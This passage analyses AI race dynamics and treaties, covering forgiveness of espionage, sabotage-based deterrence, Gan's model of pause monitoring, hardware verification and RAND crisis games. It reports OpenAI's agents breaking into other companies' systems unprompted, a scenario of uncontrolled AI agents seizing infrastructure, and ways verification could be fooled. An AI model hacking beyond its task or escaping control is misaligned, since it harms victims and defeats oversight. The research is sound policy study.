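The best evidence that the accident mattered is that Altman and Amodei both said the break-ins had affected their thinking. But this is only their own account, and both had other reasons to speak up. When Amodei published his essay, congressional elections were less than two months away, data centres were unpopular, and legislators were looking for ways to crack down on AI. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid regulation on someone else's terms. An Anthropic researcher had also just resigned with a dire warning about the technology.

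A slowdown might most suit the company in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. This test of sincerity is reasonable but harsh, since a company may honestly want a joint slowdown but refuse to slow down alone because it fears its rivals will race.

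Some of the people involved had wanted a slowdown before the accident. Demis Hassabis, for example, had said in Davos that he would probably support a pause if everyone joined. The break-ins may therefore have done more to help people express a wish to cooperate than to create that wish.

The rivals who joined the agreements were also the easiest to bring together. The companies were mostly American or European, and neither the American nor the Chinese government signed the Paris Call. Berkowitz reported in September that nobody in China was changing their mind in a similar way. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call, and nobody agreed to a specific limit on how fast AI may advance. The events of 2026 therefore support a modest version of the 2020 finding, in which a shared threat makes it easier for rivals to promise more openness.

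### Why a victim might overlook a theft

The 2020 paper lists espionage, sabotage, poaching and tariffs among the hostile acts that players could sometimes excuse when a common threat emerged. The threat does not undo the harm from these acts, but the best explanation is that refusing to excuse them could lose the victim a partner it now needs.

Suppose a government discovers that a rival has stolen research from one of its companies. Punishing the rival would be worth 6, mainly because it would discourage further thefts, but it would carry a 30 per cent chance of ending talks on AI safety. In quiet times an agreement is worth 10, so the expected loss from endangering the talks is 3, and the government does better to punish. If an accident raises the value of an agreement to 30, the expected loss rises to 9, and the government does better to leave the theft unpunished, even though it may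 be just as angry as before.

Some hostile acts are easier to overlook than others. A government can lift a tariff as part of a deal, so an existing tariff is useful in bargaining. Poaching researchers is often legal, and they may bring knowledge of safety to their new employer. Theft of research cannot be undone in the same way, because the thief can keep a copy. It may leave the leader less room for caution, but it also gives the thief less need to rush. Sabotage is probably the hardest to excuse, because the victim has to wonder whether the next attack will be worse.

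Espionage was so common in Intelligence Rising that a team that refused to make deals with thieves might have had no partners. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) or secret methods was among the most common events in all their games.

Something similar happened on a small scale after the break-ins of 2026. Amodei could have used the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident (OAI-HF) against his main competitor, but he wrote that it would be a mistake to see it as one company's failure. He acknowledged less severe incidents at Anthropic and urged every frontier company to "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them". In November, Hugging Face signed the Paris Call alongside OpenAI, whose agents had broken into its systems four months earlier. Signing the same declaration does not amount to forgiveness, though, and OpenAI had not ordered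 the attack.

### How one mistake becomes a feud

Game theorists have studied forgiveness mostly through tit-for-tat, the strategy that won both of Axelrod's tournaments. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. This works well as long as nobody makes a mistake.

Suppose A and B both use tit-for-tat, and in round 2 one of B's agencies launches a cyberattack that B's leaders never approved.

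| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects by mistake | 0, 5 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |

A punishes the attack in round 3, B retaliates in round 4, and they continue to alternate. Each side now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and a second mistake at the wrong moment can leave both defecting, for 1 point each a round. In a very long game with rare mistakes, two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points a round, the same as if they had chosen every move by coin toss.

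In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund used computer simulations in which many strategies competed, moves sometimes went wrong, and the more successful strategies became more common. Strategies that nearly always defected did well at first by exploiting the others. Once their victims became scarce, a strategy close to strict tit-for-tat spread, and a more forgiving version then replaced it.

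This version, generous tit-for-tat, always answers cooperation with cooperation but also cooperates after some defections. With the payoffs used here, the right share of defections to forgive is

min(1 − 2/3, 2/4) = 1/3.

The two terms correspond to two ways of exploiting a forgiving player. A rival that always defects gets 5 when the player forgives and 1 when the player retaliates. If the player forgives a share *q* of defections, the rival averages 1 + 4*q*, which beats the 3 it would get by cooperating only if *q* is above one half. A subtler rival defects once and then goes back to cooperating. It gains 2 points by defecting, then loses 3 in the next round if the player retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. The expected loss is at least as large as the gain only if *q* is at most one third.

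At this level of generosity, a mistake leads on average to two retaliations before somebody forgives. There is a 9 per cent chance of six or more, so even generous players can have a fairly long feud. Forgiveness also has to be unpredictable, because if a player openly forgave every third defection, its rival would know which attacks would go unpunished.

The theory explains why a player should sometimes overlook mistakes, but espionage is usually deliberate. A government that plans a theft and keeps what it stole may well do it again. Generous tit-for-tat tolerates some deliberate defections only because the player cannot tell them from accidents.

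Still, accidents may become a larger share of cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies although nobody had told them to. If a Chinese laboratory had been among the victims, the Chinese government might have found it hard to believe this was an accident. Governments can also blame the wrong country for an attack, or mistake a criminal attack for a state one. Any of these errors could start a feud between governments that wanted to cooperate.

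### Spies in a wartime alliance

The Soviet Union spied on the American atomic bomb project while the two countries were allies against Germany. In September 1943 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told President Roosevelt that Soviet agents were already obtaining secret information. On 31 December 1944 he wrote in his diary that he knew the Russians were spying on the work, although he thought they had not yet learned anything of real importance.

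He was too optimistic. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team that August, was a Soviet spy. In 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

The United States did not break off the alliance over the Soviet spying it knew about. It kept sending the Soviet Union supplies, worth about 11 billion dollars over the war, because the Soviet army was doing most of the land fighting against Germany. Security officers dealt with suspects quietly. When they saw Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the atomic bomb project, meeting a Soviet agent, the army called him up for active duty and posted him far away.

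This patience ended soon after the common enemy was defeated. The United States cut back its supplies within days of Germany's surrender in May 1945. That September, three days after Japan formally surrendered, a Soviet cipher clerk named Igor Gouzenko left the embassy in Ottawa with documents about a spy ring. Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, hesitated at first because he feared damaging relations with Moscow, and his government kept the affair secret until February 1946. Arrests and trials followed. In August 1946 Congress restricted the sharing of atomic secrets so tightly that even Britain lost access. A British court sent Fuchs to prison in 1950, and in 1953 the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for a conspiracy that had begun during the war.

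The case fits the forward-looking explanation well. The allies overlooked the espionage while they needed each other, and later punished some of those wartime acts. But ignorance also played a part, since Roosevelt might have reacted differently if he had known about Fuchs. The alliance did not create much trust. Stimson believed the United States should not share its secret with the Soviet Union until it was sure of getting something real in return.

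An AI agreement that depends on a recent scare could collapse in the same way. If companies fix the fault behind an accident, or if several years pass without another, governments may again hold against each other the thefts they had agreed to overlook. They would be wise to use the period of alarm to set up arrangements that remain useful after it ends. Amodei seems to have had something like this in mind in November, when he moved on to principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

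### When forgiveness invites attack

Avin and colleagues did not report how many hostile acts players excused or how many led to retaliation, so "sometimes" could mean two games or ten. Players could also excuse only the acts they had discovered. In the free-form games, a discussion after the game was when the facilitator revealed everything that had been hidden, too late for a theft to affect the negotiations. A player who has lost simulated research can forgive a theft more easily than a president who has to explain it to voters.

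Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that running the later games has made them much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. The theft of a leading model could start such a conflict, since some last-turn thefts led to rapid escalation. A shared threat may lead the victim to excuse the theft, but only if the victim fears the technology more than it fears the thief.

Rivals may also learn to expect forgiveness. Suppose a government values a stolen model at 4 and the punishment for stealing it at −10, and the victim is certain to find out. Stealing is worthwhile if the government thinks the victim is more than 60 per cent likely to excuse it. A government that expects a crisis to make everyone negotiate therefore has a reason to steal as much as it can beforehand.

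An amnesty would reduce this problem if the parties agreed to ignore thefts before a date that had already passed and to punish later ones. A victim can also look for punishments that do not endanger the agreement, as the American army did when it sent Hiskey away. Neither method helps much against thefts that nobody detects.

### Sabotage as a way of enforcing restraint

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives sabotage a more positive role than Root does. The paper introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and explains how the threat of sabotage would work.

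Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures. A state begins by spying on its rival's AI projects. If it sees a dangerous bid for dominance, it can secretly interfere with the work, for example through insiders or hacking. It could then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Since each state knows that its rivals can do this, it should see little point in racing for dominance in secret. To keep the system stable, they want states to make the ladder clear in advance, build large data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

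For the threat to work, a rival has to notice the sprint in time and be able to stop it. Suppose a state gains 30 from a successful sprint and loses 20 from one that ends in sabotage. It should hold back if it thinks sabotage has more than a 60 per cent chance of succeeding. If its rivals have a 70 per cent chance of noticing the sprint and an 80 per cent chance of stopping it once they notice, the combined chance is 56 per cent, which is slightly too low to deter the state.

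In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold focused on how hard it is to detect what a rival is doing. A state might miss a breakthrough in methods that needs no new buildings, or mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance. The second error can easily be more common. If one large project in 20 is a real bid, and the warning signs appear in 80 per cent of real bids and 20 per cent of ordinary projects, about five out of six projects that show the signs are harmless. Defenders of deterrence can reply that spies do better than this, since it is hard to keep a large project secret from all of a leading laboratory's many employees.

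Another objection is that nuclear deterrence relies on threats to retaliate after an attack, whereas the new system would require a state to attack a rival that has not attacked anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when a state cannot convincingly promise not to use AI to dominate others. Threatening sabotage might restrain such a state, but carrying out the threat might start the war.

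The proposal also relies on a good deal of forgiveness. A state whose project is sabotaged has to accept this as the enforcement of a known rule. If it retaliates, the feud resumes, with data centres as targets. The state would also have to tolerate constant spying, because its rivals need to know what it is building. States have tolerated this kind of spying before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the satellites they used to check each other's compliance with arms agreements. This tolerance took years to develop, as the Soviet Union had denounced such satellites as illegal espionage in the early 1960s. Satellites were also easier to tolerate, because they can photograph a missile silo without damaging it. A hacker who can read the files in a data centre may also be able to destroy them, so the owner cannot easily tell whether an intruder has come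 to spy or to attack.

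## Why agreements break and what holds them together

Players of Intelligence Rising rarely agreed to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly. When they did, the facilitator could run an optional defection check, privately asking each party whether it was keeping to the agreement. Cheating was harder if the parties had put more effort into verification. Even so, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that at least one team usually defected, and that the defector had plenty of AI researchers.

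Agreements would often break even among fairly honest players. If four parties each have an 80 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all four comply is only 41 per cent. A well-staffed team also gains more from cheating, because its secret projects are more likely to succeed.

The check may exaggerate the problem, because privately inviting players to cheat can give them the idea, and they face no consequences for breaking a treaty once the game is over. Within the games, though, stability fell sharply when deception caused an agreement to collapse.

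### Companies, presidents and the final decision

A government can sign a treaty in good faith and still break it because its companies carry on in secret. In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, American companies went behind their government's back much more often than Chinese companies did. Players on the two Chinese teams often sat at the same table and planned their moves together without being told to. The American government usually had to offer its companies something in return for cooperation, such as favourable regulation. Late in the game, those companies could spend as much on AI as the government could, or more.

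China has two worries when it signs a treaty with the United States. The US government may not intend to honour the treaty, and it may be unable to control American companies. Rigorous audits would help with the second worry, but players rarely prioritised them.

American elections caused a different kind of failure. The game holds one every two rounds, or four years, and decides it by a dice roll adjusted for factors such as unemployment and foreign interference. American teams often used their scarce actions to try to win. When a Republican replaced a Democrat as president, they often dropped the previous strategy, and other states could no longer rely on American promises. The facilitators say these games tended to end badly.

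This is weak evidence about real Republican presidents. Players portrayed them very differently, and the facilitators found that even American players struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties. The safer conclusion is that any large change of leadership puts an agreement at risk. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran after a change of president, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Inspections that can detect cheating do not stop a new leader from abandoning a deal.

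The last failure comes when a system is ready to deploy. The facilitators reported that no team ever chose to wait because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew a good deal about AI risk. Fear of a rival could explain this. Suppose a safe victory is worth 100 to a team, losing the race is worth 20, and a disaster is worth 0. Deploying a system that is 80 per cent likely to be safe has an expected value of 80. Waiting one round would make the system 95 per cent likely to be safe, but a rival might deploy first. Waiting is better only if the team thinks the chance of a rival deploying first is below 20 per cent.

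The game's format may also have contributed, since a team that waits on the last turn may have no later turn to use its improved system. Either way, an agreement is fragile if it relies on the leading team to stop voluntarily at the end. The parties would do better to settle in advance who may deploy, and on what evidence.

### The agreement clock

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is Plan A, a scenario in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by a team of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project. They present the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040.

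In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) argues that a pause between two rivals becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts, even if both comply and neither gains ground.

Gan's model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 11 per cent of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows as it catches up and takes 12 months to close the gap.

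During a mutual pause, both countries stop capability research but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. But they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research has diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles once a year. If the follower starts to cheat after 24 months, it has four times the research capacity it had at the start and needs only 5.74 months to catch up. This is the leader's response window, the time it has to act on a secret advance before that advance becomes decisive.

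The amount of monitoring needed to deter the follower depends on what each outcome is worth. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperation and 1.0 from an open race. A country gets 3.2 if it advances secretly without being caught, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while its rival advances. If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and both countries end up in the open race.

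A cheat who has a probability *p* of being caught in time can expect 3.2 − 2.2*p*. This equals the 2.5 from cooperating when *p* is about 32 per cent, so the monitoring has to be at least that likely to work within the window. If monitoring would turn up a secret advance at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*). Deterrence therefore requires

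*m* ≥ 0.383/*w*.

If the window halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring. Gan assumes that monitoring at a rate of *m* per month reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so the highest rate it will accept is 0.056 per month. That rate is enough only if the window is at least 6.89 months long, which Gan calls the critical window.

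| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of cooperation after that cost | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The window shrinks to its critical length at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. Before that point, cooperation is possible but not certain, because both countries racing is also an equilibrium throughout.

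The protection is also weak. With just enough monitoring to deter a rational rival, a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To cut this to 10 per cent, a government would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. That would reduce its payoff by 5.2, more than three times the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing.

### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
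|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer. Gan applies a simulated risk reduction of 32 per cent to the chance of catastrophe under cooperation, which falls from 10 to 6.8 per cent. This raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and each country will pay a little more for monitoring. Together these changes shorten the critical window to 5.44 months. Halving the cost of monitoring works more directly. The date of 31.8 months reflects the planned pause of 36 months. After that date, the pause would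 end before a cheat could catch up.

Closely matched rivals have a harder time making an agreement work. A follower with the leader's computing power relies on its own research and catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, so an agreement cannot start at the original monitoring cost, though it can at half that cost.

Gan acknowledges that much of this is assumed. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan chose the other main inputs, including the growth of computing power, the cost of monitoring, the risk of catastrophe in each outcome, and how much countries value surviving and controlling the future. The leader could cheat too, and Gan fixes the follower's time to respond at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the date can fall to month 12.4. The exact dates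 therefore mean little, but the mechanism does not depend on these choices. As long as computing power keeps growing during a pause, a secret advance takes less time.

A more questionable assumption is that a follower wins something decisive by overtaking a leader that has stopped. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of AI first if it restarts on schedule after 36 months. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

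The threat to restart also has to be believable. It is believable in the main example because racing is worth 1.0 to the leader and waiting only 0.6. In the AI Futures Project's much more dangerous scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather let the follower cheat than join in, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough for the threat to work, and cooperation can then be sustained until month 10.4.

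Greater danger can encourage restraint but also make it harder to enforce. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a higher hazard makes firms more willing to slow down. In Gan's model, it also makes a country less willing to punish a rival that speeds up. A government that wants to deter cheating may therefore need a response less dangerous than a full race, such as sanctions on chips or a partial restart.

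### What inspectors would have to check

Gan treats monitoring as something countries can buy by the unit. In practice, inspectors would have to find the chips, check what they are used for, and look for undeclared models.

Finding the chips is the most familiar part. Satellites can spot a large data centre by its size and heat, customs records and electricity use can reveal where chips have gone, and whistleblowers can point inspectors to sites these methods miss. But while a government can show inspectors every data centre it has declared, it cannot easily prove that it has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this problem among the main obstacles to checking an AI agreement, although it concludes that verification may be workable.

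Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one (inference). A rule that allows only inference is simpler to enforce. Inspectors can rerun a random sample of the declared jobs and compare the results. If 1 per cent of the jobs were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

The alternative is to permit some training and check that it stays within agreed limits, for example on the amount of computing power used. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that this is probably harder to check but would let some development continue. Lui thinks inference-only checks have some use but warns against relying on them alone. One weakness is that AI agents can do research, and running them counts as inference. A country could obey a ban on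 training and still use its data centres to find better ways to train models later.

Some of the newest tools work from outside the chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) put a sensor around the power supply of a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI work, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson then fitted a detector to the current drawn during permitted use, when the GPU was either running inference or idle, so the detector needed no examples of cheating.

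The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of recording that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five different ways. When Kimpson mixed training with permitted inference, it caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

This is impressive for a sensor that never reads the model or its data, but a treaty would have to use it on a much larger scale. If each chip in a data centre of 100,000 had its own detector with the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine the signals or ignore brief ones, which might make cheating easier to hide.

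The method can also fail if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record what permitted work looks like. The detector can then treat training as normal and miss it later without any sign of a problem. Inspectors would therefore need to control that recording, even if they could stay outside afterwards.

Another approach uses cryptography. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove mathematically that a given response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check whether companies comply with rules on pacing. The proofs would make it hard to pass off one model as another, but they cannot reveal an undeclared model running elsewhere.

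None of these verification tools is ready for a treaty yet. David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who says he is not an expert, reviewed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*. He thinks a pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. He thinks better tools would mainly make a treaty cheaper, because the data centres could be switched back on for permitted work. In Gan's model, cheaper verification also lets a pause last longer.

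### How Plan A would verify a pause

Plan A's first step is to control the chip supply. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and a few factories make them, nearly all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, explains that both governments would order these factories to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send auditors to check.

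The two governments would then trace existing chips using sales records and by looking for the largest data centres, which are very hard to hide. They would move the chips into licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of the chips. Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

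Under the plan, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would verify what they were doing, without a world regulator, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox. They put the initial cost of the hardware at less than ten billion dollars, which would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. If that is right, cost is unlikely to prevent a verified pause.

A rival needs to know about more than a country's chips, because a better method could let that country do more with the chips it has. Plan A therefore requires companies to publish all their AI research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains this proposal as a way to learn which developments are frightening and stop them. Publishing the research would also let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

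This is in some tension with Gan's results, since rivals that are level have less time to respond to each other. Public research would also help a cheat make better use of hidden chips. But a cheat would have very few of them, which makes the plan more promising. Under Gan's assumptions, a secret project with 1.5 per cent of a full programme's computing power would have about 12 per cent of its research capacity. Suppose two countries are level, and a secret advance becomes decisive once it matches the progress a full programme makes in its first 12 months. At the start of a pause, the hidden project would need about 38 months to get that far. After two years, if its stock of chips had grown as fast as everyone else's, it would need about 19 months, compared with less than four for a full programme.

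Even with that growth, the response window would stay above Gan's critical 6.89 months for about four years of Plan A's five-year pause. If the controls on new chips worked, the hidden stock would grow more slowly and the window would last longer. So for a long pause, limiting a cheater's computing power may matter more than detecting the cheating quickly.

The argument depends on the hidden share being small. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project on 1.5 per cent of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But in *Additional research for Plan A* its members acknowledge that many of them had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain. If a country hid 15 per cent, the same calculation with Gan's formulas gives about 22 months rather than 38 at the start of the pause, and about 9 months after two years.

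The plan also has to survive politically until 2040. Astral Codex Ten considers the collapse of the deal the biggest risk of going too slowly, and notes that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. The United States would hold presidential elections in 2032 and 2036. If each had a 30 per cent chance of ending the agreement, the agreement would have a 49 per cent chance of surviving both.

### When openness makes a state less secure

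Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman raised a more basic objection in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A state has to see enough of its rival's weapons to be sure the rival is complying, but the same information may help it attack. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, no agreement is possible, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for forbidden weapons. American intelligence agencies used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998 the inspectors left, and American and British forces began bombing Iraq within a day. A government that remembers this may refuse inspections even if it has nothing forbidden to hide.

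An inspector who could examine an AI model closely enough to judge what it can do might also be able to copy it, and a rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Gan's model leaves these dangers out because it counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Including them could easily change the result. At the start of the pause, cooperation is worth 0.64 more to each country than racing. If the danger from joining the agreement outweighed that margin for each country, neither would join. By month 18 the margin is only 0.04, so almost any extra danger would end the agreement.

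In response, engineers are trying to give inspectors the evidence they need without exposing other secrets. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to models or data centres, as FAR.AI reported in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Their topics included sensors like Kimpson's and zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A country could in principle prove that a training run stayed below a limit while keeping the model and its data private.

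These tools ease the conflict between openness and security but don't remove it. A chip's electric current can reveal more than the type of work the chip is doing. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to protect American AI research from Chinese spies and saboteurs, treats such leaks as a security problem. A sensor that reassures a treaty inspector could therefore also help a spy. A device that a rival installs inside a data centre could do more harm, so both sides would want to take it apart and check it first. Proofs about a computation also can't hide the data centre's location.

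The AI Futures Project proposes nearly the opposite: making all research public, so that inspectors have much less to steal. Its plan would also deliberately leave data centres vulnerable, an arrangement it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side's newest computers would be where the other could reach them, so a country that broke the agreement could expect to lose the machines it needed to win.

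This plan responds to Coe and Vaynman's worry about exposure by using that exposure to hold the agreement together. It works best if neither side can destroy the other's computers without losing its own. Otherwise, a country that feared an attack on its data centres would have a reason to strike first, as in the crises that Jervis described. A government that saw its AI systems as essential to its defence would also be reluctant to accept the plan.

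### Which support for which failure

Agreements fail in several ways, and a measure that prevents one failure may do nothing about another.

| Support | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A party cheats in secret | It does not stop a party that leaves openly |
| A credible response | Cheating pays even after discovery | The victim may fear a race more than it fears the cheat |
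| A joint project | Each side fears what the other is building | Members can still run secret projects at home |
| State control of companies | Companies break their government's promises | It gives the government, and whoever leads it next, much more power |

Monitoring and a credible response depend on each other, since a country that finds cheating but does nothing will not deter anyone. But a country that keeps its researchers and chips ready to restart at once in order to respond is also ready to cheat at once. The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance how quickly each may restart and what evidence would justify restarting.

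Midway through the game, players often created joint organisations, such as an industry body for AI safety. A fully shared project to build transformative AI would go further. If scientists from both countries worked on the same system, neither government would have to guess what the other's scientists were doing on it, and the countries could share the benefits. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare the idea to the International Space Station and the Large Hadron Collider. They think that without such a project, a failure to protect AI systems from theft is one of the most likely triggers of a major war late in a race.

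A joint project would still need verification, because its members would learn valuable techniques and could take them home to a secret programme. The parties would need to keep track of chips outside the project. They would also have to decide who controls the finished system.

The facilitators report that nationalisation, especially alongside an international agreement, solved the coordination problem most effectively and gave players the best chance of winning. One reason is that fewer parties then have to keep their word. If each party has an 80 per cent chance of complying, an agreement among two governments and two independent companies has a 41 per cent chance of holding. If each government fully controls its company, only the two governments have to comply, and the chance rises to 64 per cent.

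Under state control, a government also knows directly what its researchers are doing and can move them to safety work without first offering a company favourable regulation. A government that answers for the whole country has more reason to care about a disaster than a company that could lose only its own business.

However, the evidence comes from a small number of games and partly reflects how the facilitators ran them. The facilitators considered full nationalisation acceptable in China but not in the West. When an American team tried it, the facilitator usually required extra rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company. Facilitators also differed somewhat in how they resolved such attempts. The games are therefore better evidence of what might happen after a successful nationalisation than of how likely one is.

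American teams more often partnered with their companies. The government protected the project, but the companies often kept the final decision on deployment. This left the most dangerous decision with the players who, according to the facilitators, were most likely to cut corners near the end.

Nationalisation can also make a race more dangerous. In one of the facilitators' examples, China takes over Baidu and gains a decisive advantage in cyber power. A rival may see such a takeover as preparation for war, even if the government intends to enforce a treaty. Combining a company's AI with a state's army also makes the fear of domination more reasonable and leaves no outside company to refuse an order or expose a secret project.

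State control does not protect an agreement from elections either, because the powers that let one president make the country's leading AI project comply with a treaty also let the next president break it. Plan A leaves companies in private hands and makes their research public, so more parties could break the rules, but more people could also notice violations.

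## What other simulations found

The 2020 finding comes from one game, whose designers also ran the sessions. Other teams have since run simulated crises with officials, researchers and language models (AI systems that work with text, such as ChatGPT). These teams were studying their own questions, so each simulation covers only part of what Avin and colleagues reported.

### RAND's two-hour crises

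RAND runs the largest series, called Infinite Potential. According to RAND's Rich Girven, the team had held 52 sessions by October 2025, using nine scenarios. Participants had put in a total of more than 1,400 hours, or about 13 people per two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now gives a total in the hundreds. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in the same format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

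In a typical American session, the participants play the president's top security advisers. An expert briefs them on an AI crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and a facilitator leads their discussion of what to do. They then learn how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and recommend a response. There is no score and no Chinese team, and the session ends before anyone carries out the recommendation. These exercises can therefore show what makes American advisers want to cooperate with China, but not whether China would agree or whether an agreement would last.

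*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of Two Moonshots, a scenario that directly tests attitudes to racing. In it, American intelligence learns that China will spend 200 billion dollars to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's, while those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players disagreed about how much the first country to build AGI would gain. Those who expected a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures.

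In the model by Roussel and colleagues, whether states race or pause depends largely on the same two judgements: how bad a catastrophe would be and how much the winner would gain. People discussing policy reasoned in similar terms, which counts in the model's favour, although some may have chosen arguments to suit a conclusion they had already reached.

The participants all had the same briefing and worked for the same fictional president, yet they could not agree on whether the main threat was AI or China. Whether a country sees a common threat may therefore depend on who happens to be advising its leader.

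The advisers also wanted to know whether the claims were true. China might miss its deadline, and the American company might be exaggerating. But a government that believes either claim may start racing before anyone has checked it.

### When nobody knows who attacked

An accident can unite rivals only if they can tell it was an accident. RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on the United States that takes over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks come in from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents no one controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems everywhere and have begun to take over factories.

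Another *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions with 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former American officials and the rest were analysts. One group consisted mostly of junior analysts and another entirely of officials.

All four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI. They wanted the two countries to lock down their networks before the agents could spread further. They also wanted a private channel to China to be in place before the crisis began, because it would be hard to build one in a week. Their agreement supports the 2020 claim about common threats, and it is more persuasive because the groups had such different experience.

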